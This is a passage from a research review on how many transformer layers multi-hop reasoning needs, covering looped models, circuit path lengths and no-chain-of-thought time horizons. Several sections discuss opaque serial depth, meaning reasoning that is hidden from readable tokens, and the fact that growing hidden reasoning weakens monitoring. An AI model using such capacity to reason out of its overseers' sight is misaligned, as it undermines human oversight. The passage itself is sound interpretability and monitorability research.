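How the methods compare also depends heavily on the set-up. On the same version of MQuAKE, Yao and colleagues reported 63 percent for CaKE and 9 percent for ROME in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues reported 35 percent for CaKE and 39 percent for ROME in Qwen2.5-7B. The different model versions might explain some of this, but the two methods' ranking is reversed, so MCircKE's lead over CaKE may not hold in other set-ups.

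Finding a circuit for each edit takes several backward passes, which could be too slow for frequent updates to a very large model. Circuits for different facts overlapped much more than random sets did, so they may be reusable. Zhao and colleagues evaluated only one edit at a time, and edits that share attention heads might interfere with each other.

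## How many layers does a problem with many steps require?

When a small model answers a question by looking up a chain of facts in its weights, it needs roughly one more layer for each additional fact. If the prompt contains the steps instead, the model can join several at once, so the number of layers it needs can grow much more slowly than the length of the chain. Nearly all the evidence comes from models trained from scratch on a single artificial task.

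### Why width cannot always replace depth

A transformer layer can do a huge number of operations in parallel, but only a few in sequence. Complexity theorists measure the sequential steps a computation needs by its circuit depth, the number of steps it takes with unlimited parallel processors. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) applies this measure to transformers.

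Some problems seem to require their steps to be done one after another. Suppose five people sit in a row and each instruction rearranges them. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses rearrangements like these to argue that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no model with a fixed number of layers can follow lists of instructions of every length. The conjecture does not determine how fast the number of layers must grow as the lists get longer. Other problems have shortcuts. If each instruction only moves someone a certain number of seats around a circular table, the model can add up all the moves in parallel.

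A wide network can also avoid depth by storing the answer to every possible question. But with 20 relations, there are 160,000 ways to chain four of them and 25.6 billion ways to chain eight, so there are soon too many answers to store. Vompa and Tammet (2026) note a similar problem for logical deduction in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. Under standard assumptions, a model with a fixed number of layers would need, in the worst case, a width that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

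### Longer chains need much more training data

Yao and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts about 500 people, linked by 20 relations such as "teacher" and "instructor". The training text included every fact and a sample of the possible questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models then had to answer new questions immediately. A second dataset had 250 people and 10 relations. The table gives the smallest number of training questions that brought accuracy above 80 percent, and its share of all possible questions.

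| Chain | 20 relations | Share of possible questions | 10 relations | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 20,000 | 50% | 4,000 | 80% |
| 3 hops | 200,000 | 25% | 20,000 | 40% |
| 4 hops | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 80,000 | 16% |

In the larger dataset, each extra hop multiplied the number of questions needed by ten. This growth looks exponential, but three chain lengths are few for fitting a curve, and the researchers did not test fewer two-hop questions than the first row shows. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, needed the same numbers of questions on the smaller dataset.

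A longer chain involves more facts and more possible combinations of relations. To find out which matters, Yao and colleagues kept the chain at four hops but allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions. The model needed only 20,000 questions to learn this version of the task, and that number rose rapidly as they allowed more relations. They conclude that longer chains require more training questions mainly because they have more combinations. This is plausible, but the experiment may also have shortened the chain. If the first two relations never change, the model can learn them as a single step by memorising which person they lead to from each of the 100 possible starting people.

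When the model learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million, plus 132,000 shorter ones. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped much less. During staged training, the circuit for the first hop formed early, in the shallow layers, and later stages added lookups on top of it. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can build a circuit for a complex task from a circuit for a simpler one, at least when the training encourages it.

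### One more layer for each hop

Yao and colleagues also varied the number of layers, using the dataset with 10 relations and enough questions for a 12-layer model to succeed.

| Chain | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The model needed three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops to get above 90 percent. This pattern of one extra layer per extra hop depends on the cut-off. Four layers were enough for both three and four hops by the 80 percent standard that the researchers used for the data experiment.

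Evidence from inside the model supports the linear pattern better than the accuracies do. In a 12-layer model, Yao and colleagues patched in states from questions that differed in only one of the people along the chain. Changing the first person mattered most in layer 1, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later people in deeper layers. The lookups therefore happened in order, as the step-by-step view predicts, without the inversions that researchers later found in Llama 3 8B.

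They also proved a lower bound on the number of layers L for a chain of k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Let d be the width of the residual stream, p the number of bits in each value, and H the number of heads per layer. The relations come before the person's name in the prompt, so the model processes them before it has processed the name. The last four positions can receive information about the relations only through attention. Each head can bring each position at most pd bits, so together they receive at most 4LpdH bits. For suitably chosen relations, a chain of k relations can have at least (3/2)ᵏ different overall effects, and it takes more than k/2 bits to tell them apart. So 4LpdH must be at least k/2, and rearranging gives the bound.

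The number of layers must therefore eventually grow in proportion to the length of the chain if everything else stays fixed. But the theorem cannot explain the accuracies in the table. For GPT-2 small, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit values, 8pdH is about 1.18 million, so the theorem would not require a second layer until the chain had more than a million hops. The proof also assumes that attention does not depend on the person in the question. Yao and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable but do not know whether the result holds without it.

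### Joining steps in parallel

The position is different when the prompt contains the steps. Suppose it lists eight links, from A→B to H→I, and asks where one ends up after eight steps from A. A model that follows one link per layer needs eight layers. A model that joins neighbouring links needs three:

| After | Links available |
|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F, F→G, G→H, H→I |
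| One layer of joining | A→C, C→E, E→G, G→I |
| Two layers | A→E, E→I |
| Three layers | A→I |

For a chain of 1,000 steps, joining in this way takes 10 layers instead of 1,000.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks*, worked out the limits for a transformer that uses two operations. In the first layer, it brings together the two tokens of each link. In every later layer, each position collects whatever earlier positions hold if they have a token in common with it. The maximum number of steps S with L layers is then

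2^(L−1) − 1 ≤ S ≤ (3^(L−1) − 1) / 2

The lower figure applies whatever the order of the links. The upper figure is possible because a position can match other positions at both ends of its stretch of the chain, which can triple the stretch's length in one layer. Only the part after the starting point helps with the answer, so the formula divides by two.

| Layers | Steps possible in any order | Steps possible in the best order |
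|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 40 |

By this count, the eight-step chain takes four layers if the links are in a favourable order and five if they are not. One of these layers reads in the links. Four layers are guaranteed to handle seven steps, whatever the order of the links, rather than eight, because the last position begins with only the starting token and not a whole link.

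Parallel joining saves layers but needs a wider model, because each position has to store many tokens. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, a three-layer model with a width of 128 solved 12 percent of three-step problems, while one with a width of 512 solved 99.6 percent. Accuracy was 46 percent on four-step problems, which the theory allows only in certain orders, and 25 percent on five-step problems, which it rules out. The model may have been guessing among the listed numbers, or it may have used an operation other than the two described. The upper limit applies only to those two, so a transformer that uses another could exceed it.

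### Why stored facts resist the shortcut

A model can join C→D with D→E before it has identified the start of the chain, because both links are in the prompt and share D. The phrase "the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer" does not name the person who links the two relations. "Instructor" refers to a different person depending on whose instructor is meant, so joining the relations in advance would require finding the teacher of the instructor of every person the model has stored facts about. Once the model has identified Jennifer's instructor, it needs to look up only one teacher.

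A model could store the joined relations directly during training. With 500 people and 20 relations, there are 10,000 single facts and 200,000 two-hop combinations. A model that had memorised all 200,000 could answer a four-hop question with two lookups instead of four. Memorising the four-hop answers as well would take 80 million entries. Saving layers this way requires the same kind of large table as replacing depth with width, and the model must also see enough examples to learn the table.

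### Deduction from rules

Vompa and Tammet studied a harder kind of problem in which the prompt contains all the information. The prompt lists facts and rules, such as "if A and B, then C", and the model must judge whether a given statement follows from them. The logical depth of a problem is how many rounds of applying the rules it takes to reach the statement. If the statement does not follow, the depth is the number of rounds until the rules produce nothing new.

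Two natural strategies require different numbers of layers. Forward chaining derives new facts from known ones, one round at a time, so the number of layers grows in proportion to the logical depth. Rule synthesis joins rules before applying them. From A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, one layer can produce A→C and C→E, and a second can produce A→E, so the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the depth. But rule synthesis works well only when each rule has one premise. If E requires both C and D, and each of those has two premises, the joined rule has four premises, and the number of possible joined rules can grow exponentially.

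An eight-layer model seemed to use both strategies. Vompa and Tammet tracked when its answer became readable from the hidden states. If every rule had one premise, a problem of depth 6 took about three layers, as expected from rule synthesis. If every rule had three premises, it took about six, as expected from forward chaining. Accuracy followed the same pattern. These are the results for problems of depth 6, where guessing gives about 50 percent:

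| Layers | One premise per rule | Three premises per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 59% |
| 4 | 92% | 60% |
| 8 | 95% | 81% |

They then trained models with up to 128 layers to see how many layers a model needs for its immediate answers to be as accurate as those it gives after writing out the steps. The training problems had random rules and a depth of at most 6. On new problems of the same kind and depth, immediate answers came within 1 percentage point of written reasoning once the model had 16 layers. On problems with a hierarchical structure, which the models had not trained on, this took 48 layers. Adding attention heads instead of layers never raised accuracy on the hierarchical problems above 93 percent, whereas 24 layers reached 99.3 percent.

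Forward chaining should not need 48 layers for six rounds, and Vompa and Tammet acknowledge they cannot fully explain the gap. They suggest that the models learned something in between the two strategies. The standard is also strict, since the immediate answers had to come within 1 point at every depth. The experiment only trained models on problems up to depth 6, so it does not show how many more layers models trained on deeper problems would need.

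Extra layers helped only when training included written solutions to the same problems. With these solutions, accuracy on the hierarchical problems rose from 86 percent with 8 layers to 99.6 percent with 32. Without the solutions, accuracy was 66 percent with 8 layers and 62 percent with 32. The number of layers therefore limits what a model can compute, but training determines whether the model comes close to that limit.

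### Written steps as added depth

A model runs all its layers again for each token it writes, so when an eight-layer model writes five tokens before its answer, information can pass through up to 48 layers. In Vompa and Tammet's experiments, an eight-layer model that wrote out its steps scored 97 percent on the hierarchical problems. On problems of depth 7 to 12, which were deeper than any in training, even a 128-layer model did worse without written steps (93 percent) than with them (98 percent).

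Training on written steps also changes the circuit. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, repeated the two-hop grokking experiment with an eight-layer model, but taught it to write the bridge entity before the answer. After about 4,000 training steps, the model answered new questions almost perfectly when they used facts it had practised combining. It also learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own, which the model without written steps never did.

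The circuit now had two stages, one for each token the model wrote. In the first pass, the model found the bridge entity and carried it up to the output. In the second, it looked up the answer from the written bridge entity and the second relation, and no longer used the original entity or the first relation. Because both lookups started from the first layer, the model could use a fact it had learned once in either hop. Two layers were enough for the whole task.

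The bridge entity also appeared earlier, at layer 3 instead of layer 5 for practised facts. The researchers suggest this leaves more layers for the second hop. But the second hop happens in a new pass with all eight layers available, so it is unclear why finding the bridge entity sooner would help.

### Measuring the computation between written steps

Counting layers makes designs difficult to compare, because a layer in one design can contain more serial work than a layer in another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead define opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. They measure this length in elementary operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number. Operations that can happen in parallel count as one step, so adding four numbers takes two steps, one to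 add two pairs and one to add their sums.

For example, a network might have one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and a nonlinear function. The second takes four: one to multiply, two to add four numbers, and one to apply the function. The output takes three, one to multiply and two to add, which brings the total to nine.

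Strictly, the measure refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the model's actual operations. For Gemma 3 27B and a text of T tokens, the bound is

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

At the maximum text length, the bound is 11,662 steps. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps because attention processes all positions in parallel. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has a bound of 4,490 steps.

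One lookup of a fact may take hundreds of elementary operations, and a model may use far less depth than its design allows, so these numbers are not counts of reasoning steps. The measure is more useful for comparing designs. If a model passed its hidden state back to the input 1,000 times instead of writing 1,000 tokens, and nobody could read those states, its opaque depth would be about 1,000 times as large. In a recurrent network, which passes information from one token to the next, the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. The same automatic method gave a bound of 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. The mixture-of-experts model also had only 28 layers, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

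The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count written tokens as readable because models learn to write from human text, but they warn that much more training for correct answers could make the written reasoning harder to interpret. The opaque depth would then be greater than they calculated.

### Using the same layers repeatedly

A looped model sends its hidden states through the same layers several times before it answers, which adds depth without adding weights. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a 2025 result that a shallow looped model nearly matches an ordinary one of the same total depth on arithmetic and reasoning. But the looped model has fewer weights to store facts in, and in the same 2025 work its better reasoning came with worse memorisation.

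In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested how far looping extends the chain of stored facts a model can follow. They trained a four-layer model using 200 entities and 10 relations, and added longer questions only once it reached 95 percent accuracy on the current length.

| Loops in training | Longest chain learned | Longest chain solved with extra loops | The same, after training on at most 12 hops |
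|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops | 14 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops | 19 hops |

Eight loops of four layers give 32 layers, or two for each of the 16 hops. The models failed on longer chains when run with the same number of loops as in training. Adding loops at inference let them solve these chains without further training, but only if they had been trained with more than four loops. This is good evidence that the models had learned a general lookup step that they could repeat.

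The training data did not have to grow with the chain either. Kohli and colleagues used 15,000 questions for each length, whereas Yao, Du and colleagues needed more questions for longer chains, even with a curriculum. One model took more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but once it had learned the rule, it needed very few more steps to reach 19 hops. However, the two studies used different sets of facts, so looping may not account for the whole difference.

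Looping extended the chain only up to a point. The correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The peak was lower for longer chains, so the questions that needed the most loops were also the most easily harmed by extra ones. Varying the number of loops during training slowed the decline. Stopping once the output had settled and the model's confidence was high also helped. Stopping as soon as the output settled was often too early, because the output could stay almost the same for a while when confidence was still low.

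Repeating a layer helped on deduction problems no deeper than those in training, but not on deeper ones. Vompa and Tammet compared one layer applied eight times with eight separate layers, both with MLP blocks. On hierarchical problems of depth 6 or less, the repeated layer scored 96 percent and the separate layers 89 percent. On deeper problems, both scored 63 percent.

Several groups have released looped language models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters, according to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026). In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues found that the repeated block tends to go through the same stages as an ordinary model on every loop. In many of the models they studied, each layer's state also settled to a fixed point. After that, another loop adds depth but barely changes the state, so the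 number of loops can overstate how many useful steps the model takes.

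## Do language models use longer paths for harder problems?

No study seems to have shown directly that language models use longer paths for harder problems. Pretrained models show little sign of using later layers on harder problems, though some move information between tokens over more layers when a chain of facts gets longer. Small models trained on a single task adapt more clearly to harder problems. These findings are about where in the network something happens, which can change without changing the length of the path.

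It is reasonable to expect longer paths for harder problems, because each part of the network can use only what earlier parts have produced. In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call layer depth the primary bottleneck for reasoning without written steps. But the number of layers only sets a maximum path length, so models may not use longer paths for harder problems.

### Three measures of depth

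Suppose a 30-layer model answers two questions. On the easy one, an attention head in layer 8 brings a fact to the last position, and an MLP block in layer 20 turns it into the answer. On the hard one, heads in layers 5, 8 and 11 each pass on an intermediate result, and an MLP block in layer 14 produces the answer.

| Measure | Usual method | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the answer becomes readable | logit lens | 20 | 14 |
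| Layers over which information moves between tokens | activation patching | 8 only | 5 to 11 |
| Path length | tracing a circuit | 2 parts | 4 parts |

The hard question takes the longer path, but its answer becomes readable earlier. Similarly, in the readings of Llama 3 8B that revealed layer-order inversion, the answer appeared earlier on average for four-hop questions than for two-hop ones.

*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found that models that make predictions from tables of data settled on an answer in later layers, on average, when the task was harder. It measured difficulty by the model's own accuracy, adjusted for chance. But a late answer doesn't necessarily come from a longer computation, because when a model is nearly undecided between two answers, a small adjustment in a late layer can switch it from one to the other.

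### Do harder problems use later layers?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for a shift to later layers, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80. They skipped one layer at all tokens up to some point in the answer, then measured how much the contributions of later layers changed at the tokens after that point. If eₗ is the size of the effect of skipping layer l, the depth score is the average layer number, weighted by effect:

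d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4) / 10 = 2. If the effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, the score is 3.

The problems came from MQuAKE, where the number of hops is known, and from MATH, whose mathematics problems are graded by difficulty. With 20 examples at each level, the depth score did not rise with the number of hops or the difficulty. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely affected later tokens, except for some layers at the very top. The second-half layers did affect the token the model was about to produce, and Csordás and colleagues think they mainly refine its probabilities.

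The score could miss a longer path that ends at the current token. On the Dallas question, the second lookup may happen at the word "is" and feed directly into the output. The model doesn't need the internal result for later tokens, because "Austin" is already in the text, which is the same in both runs. Skipping the layers that produced "Austin" might therefore have little effect on later tokens.

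Another of their experiments avoids this problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with an uninformative average, to see up to which layer that token still mattered. On an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network. If the model had worked through the steps in order, the tokens for later steps should have mattered in later layers. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, though the second half of the network again had little effect.

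Csordás and colleagues conclude that models do not split a problem into subproblems and combine the results. Their evidence does not fully support this, since a model can add several numbers in parallel and still combine partial sums. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the experiments in which replacing "Texas" with "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento". However, the results do make it unlikely that these models routinely leave the later steps of a problem until the second half of the network.

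They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers. If so, its paths could contain more parts even on the same easy question.

### Three datasets, twelve models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared very different kinds of problems. HellaSwag problems require a plausible continuation of a text, GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics, and AIME24 comes from a competition for high-school students. They tested 12 models from the Qwen2.5 family, including versions that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought.

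One measure Hu and colleagues used compares the direction of each layer's contribution with that of the residual stream. A negative cosine similarity suggests that the layer erases some of what is in the stream, and a positive one suggests that the layer strengthens it. They took the layer where the average similarity changes from negative to positive as the model's effective depth. Another measure uses the logit lens to find the layer where the divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum.

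| Model | Layers in model | Cosine measure: HellaSwag / GSM8K / AIME24 | Logit lens measure: HellaSwag / GSM8K / AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 17 / 20 / 18 | 25 / 25 / 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 / 30 / 30 | 40 / 40 / 42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 / 46 / 46 | 60 / 57 / 59 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth does not adapt to difficulty, though their results are consistent with a small difference between HellaSwag and the mathematics problems. By the cosine measure, the change came one to four layers later on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models, and at the same layer in the other five. AIME24 is also much harder than GSM8K, but the change came later on AIME24 than on GSM8K in only three models, earlier in four and at the same layer in five. The type of text may therefore matter more than the difficulty.

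Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the layers were 20, 1 and 24 on the three datasets. The middle figure is for GSM8K, and it is implausible that the model solves those problems in its first two layers.

Models trained to write long chains of thought had about the same effective depth as the models they were trained from. Hu and colleagues infer that these models reason better because they reason over more text, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

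Neither measure is strong evidence about path length. The change from erasing to strengthening could happen at layer 43 on both an easy problem and a hard one, even if the path passes through four earlier layers on the easy problem and twelve on the hard one.

### Family stories of two to ten hops

Curth and colleagues used a task with a more precise definition of difficulty. They gave pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters family stories of 2 to 10 hops, 100 of each length, and required a one-token answer, such as "nephew". They then applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt.

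In most of the smaller models, accuracy was poor and began to rise at the same layer regardless of the chain's length. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on the easier stories. These models evidently reached a plausible answer in earlier layers when there was less to work out.

However, models do not always output the answer that can be read from their middle layers. In its middle layers, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the correct relation first on up to half of the ten-hop stories, but at the last layer it did so on only 10 percent and often predicted a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because the model was trained on prompts in another format.

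To trace how information moves between tokens, the researchers took stories that contained only brothers and sisters and changed one relation so that the correct answer became different, for example "uncle" instead of "brother". They then copied a single state from the original story into the changed one.

- If copying the state at the changed word brings back the original answer, later tokens have not yet taken up the information, or the last token still fetches it from there.
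- If copying the state at the last token brings it back, the information has already arrived.
- If neither does, the information is probably on its way, spread over several tokens.

On longer chains, the information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also began to reach the last token earlier, though not when Curth and colleagues repeated the test on stories with more varied relations. Pretrained models used more layers to move information on longer chains, mostly because they started moving it sooner. Pretrained GPT-2 Large was an exception, as it started no sooner and finished later.

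The number of hops probably overstates the difficulty of the sibling stories. A brother's brother is usually another brother, so a model can ignore most of a ten-hop chain of siblings. Longer stories also contain more words, which could affect how information moves even if the reasoning is no harder. Adding irrelevant relations to the short stories to match the length of the long ones would separate the effect of length from the effect of harder reasoning.

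### Models trained on one task

Curth and colleagues also finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. In one version they changed only the attention weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and in the other they changed all the weights.

| | Attention weights only | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the answer becomes readable | similar for all chain lengths | later for longer chains, especially in larger models |
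| Layers that move information between tokens | more on longer chains | more on longer chains, and many more overall |
| Accuracy on stories of 11 to 15 hops | no loss | lower |
| General language ability | remains | disappears |

This is the clearest evidence that a transformer can adapt the depth of its computation to the problem. On longer chains, both versions started moving information earlier and finished later. The fully finetuned models began to work out relations while processing the story, before the question specified which two people it was about.

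The last two rows suggest a tradeoff. A general model needs its early layers to assemble words from tokens, and the models that kept this ability had fewer layers left for combining relations. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully finetuned models failed on longer stories because they already needed all their layers for stories of the lengths they were trained on.

Csordás and colleagues found a similar contrast between training methods. Their 244-million-parameter models, trained from scratch on mathematics, used more depth for later steps of a computation. The effect was stronger in a design that shares weights between layers, and stronger still when the models were trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. Finetuning a Llama model did not produce this effect on most examples, so brief finetuning may not be enough to change how a large model uses its layers.

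### Why the results differ

Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues' comparison was not controlled enough to detect adaptation, because it defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. Averaging can hide adaptation because the answer to a hard problem can be mostly easy tokens. If one token in 20 needs ten extra layers, the average rises by only half a layer.

Csordás and colleagues instead took the largest effect on later tokens for each pair of layers, then averaged over the later layers. This prevents the effect on one difficult token from being diluted, but it can also hide a difference between easy and hard problems, because even an easy problem may have one token on which a late layer matters a lot.

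The results also conflict less than they seem to. A model that starts moving information at layer 8 instead of layer 12 uses more layers, but the extra ones are early. Csordás and colleagues' score rises only when later layers become relatively more important, so in this case it would stay the same or even fall. Both results could hold for pretrained models if longer chains use more of the first half of the network while the second half refines the output.

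Differences between models may explain some of the rest. Curth and colleagues saw answers become readable earlier on easy stories in only a few of the models they tested, and they tested none as large as Llama 3.1 70B.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Some models reason in a series of hidden vectors instead of written steps, which gives them room for a longer chain of reasoning. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* tested whether they use that room. The researchers trained a small transformer, with three layers and two heads per layer, to take six hidden steps before answering. Training aligned the model's internal state just before the answer with its state after writing out the steps.

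Each hop in the task multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. The inputs 7, 3 and 4 require two hops. The first starts at 7 and gives 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, which is the intermediate result. The second gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 39.

On two-hop problems, the logit lens showed the intermediate result throughout the six hidden steps. On three-hop problems, it showed both intermediate results. With four or more hops, even 31, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably readable. Allowing up to 20 hidden steps or using up to seven layers did not produce a longer visible chain.

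The arithmetic helps to explain this. Multiplying a whole number by 10 and then dividing by 50 can leave only five remainders, so a model about to multiply by 10 needs only the current number's remainder after division by 5. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50, so multiplying by them discards some information about the current number. A model can therefore often get the answer from the last few inputs and partial information about the earlier ones.

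If the divisor is a prime number such as 41, no step discards information. With such divisors, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the researchers could directly set how much information each step preserved. In both tasks, the chain of readable intermediate results disappeared rather than grew longer when the problem could not be compressed.

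A chain may be partly present even when it can't be read with the lens. When the researchers changed an early input, restoring the original state at certain hidden steps repaired some of the errors, though the repair was generally weaker for earlier inputs. These steps evidently carry some information about the earlier part of the problem. It is uncertain whether larger models, or models that loop through their layers, behave the same way.

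### Adding in parallel

A model can also handle a harder problem with more paths side by side. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down. The attribution graph has two main paths:

- One works with approximate sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other works out the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

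Together, they give 95. A person adding on paper starts with the last digits and carries the 1, so they can't finish the second column before adding the first. The model doesn't need to follow this order, because the approximate path estimates the size of the answer without an explicit carry.

The shared adder in Llama-3.1-8B works similarly. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes how the model finds the position on each of the adder's several dials separately and in parallel. Larger sums also use dials with longer periods. The neurons for these dials are in the same MLP block, so a larger sum needs more neurons at this step but not a longer path.

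Some calculations can't be spread out like this. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and the multiplication needs the result of the addition. In the graph for this prompt, the features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as an answer, but they also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate step. The path is probably longer than the path for 4 + 5 alone. The length of the path therefore depends on whether a problem's steps must happen in order, and a set of problems graded by difficulty may not reflect that. Most people find a sum of two large numbers harder than (4 + 5) × 3, but it may require fewer sequential steps.

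### What models can do without writing anything down

In Greenblatt's tests, Gemini 3 Pro could often chain two facts, and sometimes three, without writing out steps, but no model did clearly better than chance on chains of four. Models were better at recalling and adding several numbers, such as the ages at which different people died, than at following a chain with the same number of facts. A model can recall the numbers for a sum in parallel, so the need to work in sequence seems to be part of what makes a chain hard.

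Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range of tasks. It estimates how long people typically take on tasks that a model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. This time horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019 and was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Time horizons for software tasks with written reasoning had grown about twice as fast. Redwood Research's explanation is that most gains since GPT-4 came from written reasoning.

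GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, far exceeded this trend. The researchers had expected a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra's results are consistent with the 30 minutes that the UK AI Security Institute had estimated from mathematics alone. Astra improved greatly on tasks that need sequential steps, such as following a chain of lookups. It also scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, so the tests are becoming too easy to give a precise figure.

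A less systematic test, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, found that Astra could do much more serial reasoning without visible steps than OpenAI's Sol model. The interface reported zero reasoning tokens, and Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong, both of which make a hidden chain of thought less likely.

Scores like these measure what a model can do, but not how long a path it uses. Astra could have more layers, store more facts in a usable form, or store more direct links between them. It might also run some of its layers repeatedly. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, relays a report by The Information that the model uses this technique, while Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the architecture as a rumour. Even if the report is correct, a model that loops the same number of times for every token would have the added depth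 on easy and hard questions alike. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether it uses more of that depth on hard questions.

### Circuit size and path length

No study seems to have measured path length against graded difficulty across a range of tasks in a pretrained language model. The idea that harder problems take longer paths is therefore an inference from other findings, such as that small models need extra layers for longer chains.

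Some studies report the size of circuits, which is a different quantity. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) gives these figures for Pythia-2.8B:

| Task | Nodes | Edges | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 234 | 3,412 | 0.88 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 423 | 7,834 | 0.83 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 612 | 14,234 | 0.76 |

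The three tasks differ in kind, and the larger circuits preserve less of the model's behaviour, so comparing circuit sizes doesn't show whether harder tasks need larger circuits. HellaSwag has the largest circuit here, but Hu and colleagues treated it as the easiest of their three tasks. A circuit can also grow by adding nodes side by side, as in addition, without any path getting longer.

Other circuit studies have similar limits. Li and Subramani kept a fixed share of nodes for each prompt, so their method could not show that harder questions need more nodes. Rai and colleagues point out that many other studies average edge scores over a whole dataset and return a single circuit. This would hide any difference between the dataset's easy and hard questions.

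To test whether models use longer paths for harder problems, researchers could take equally long questions with two, three and four hops, find the smallest circuit that reaches the same faithfulness on each question, and compare the path lengths. They would have to group neurons or features the same way throughout, because different groupings change the path length.

Studies of path length would need to report more than an average. Suppose that on two-hop questions a direct route of length 2 carries 40 percent of the effect and a step-by-step route of length 5 carries the rest. The weighted average is 3.8. If on four-hop questions the direct route carries 70 percent and the step-by-step route has length 9, the average barely rises, to 4.1, although the step-by-step route is nearly twice as long. Cutting each route separately would show which of them the answer depends on.
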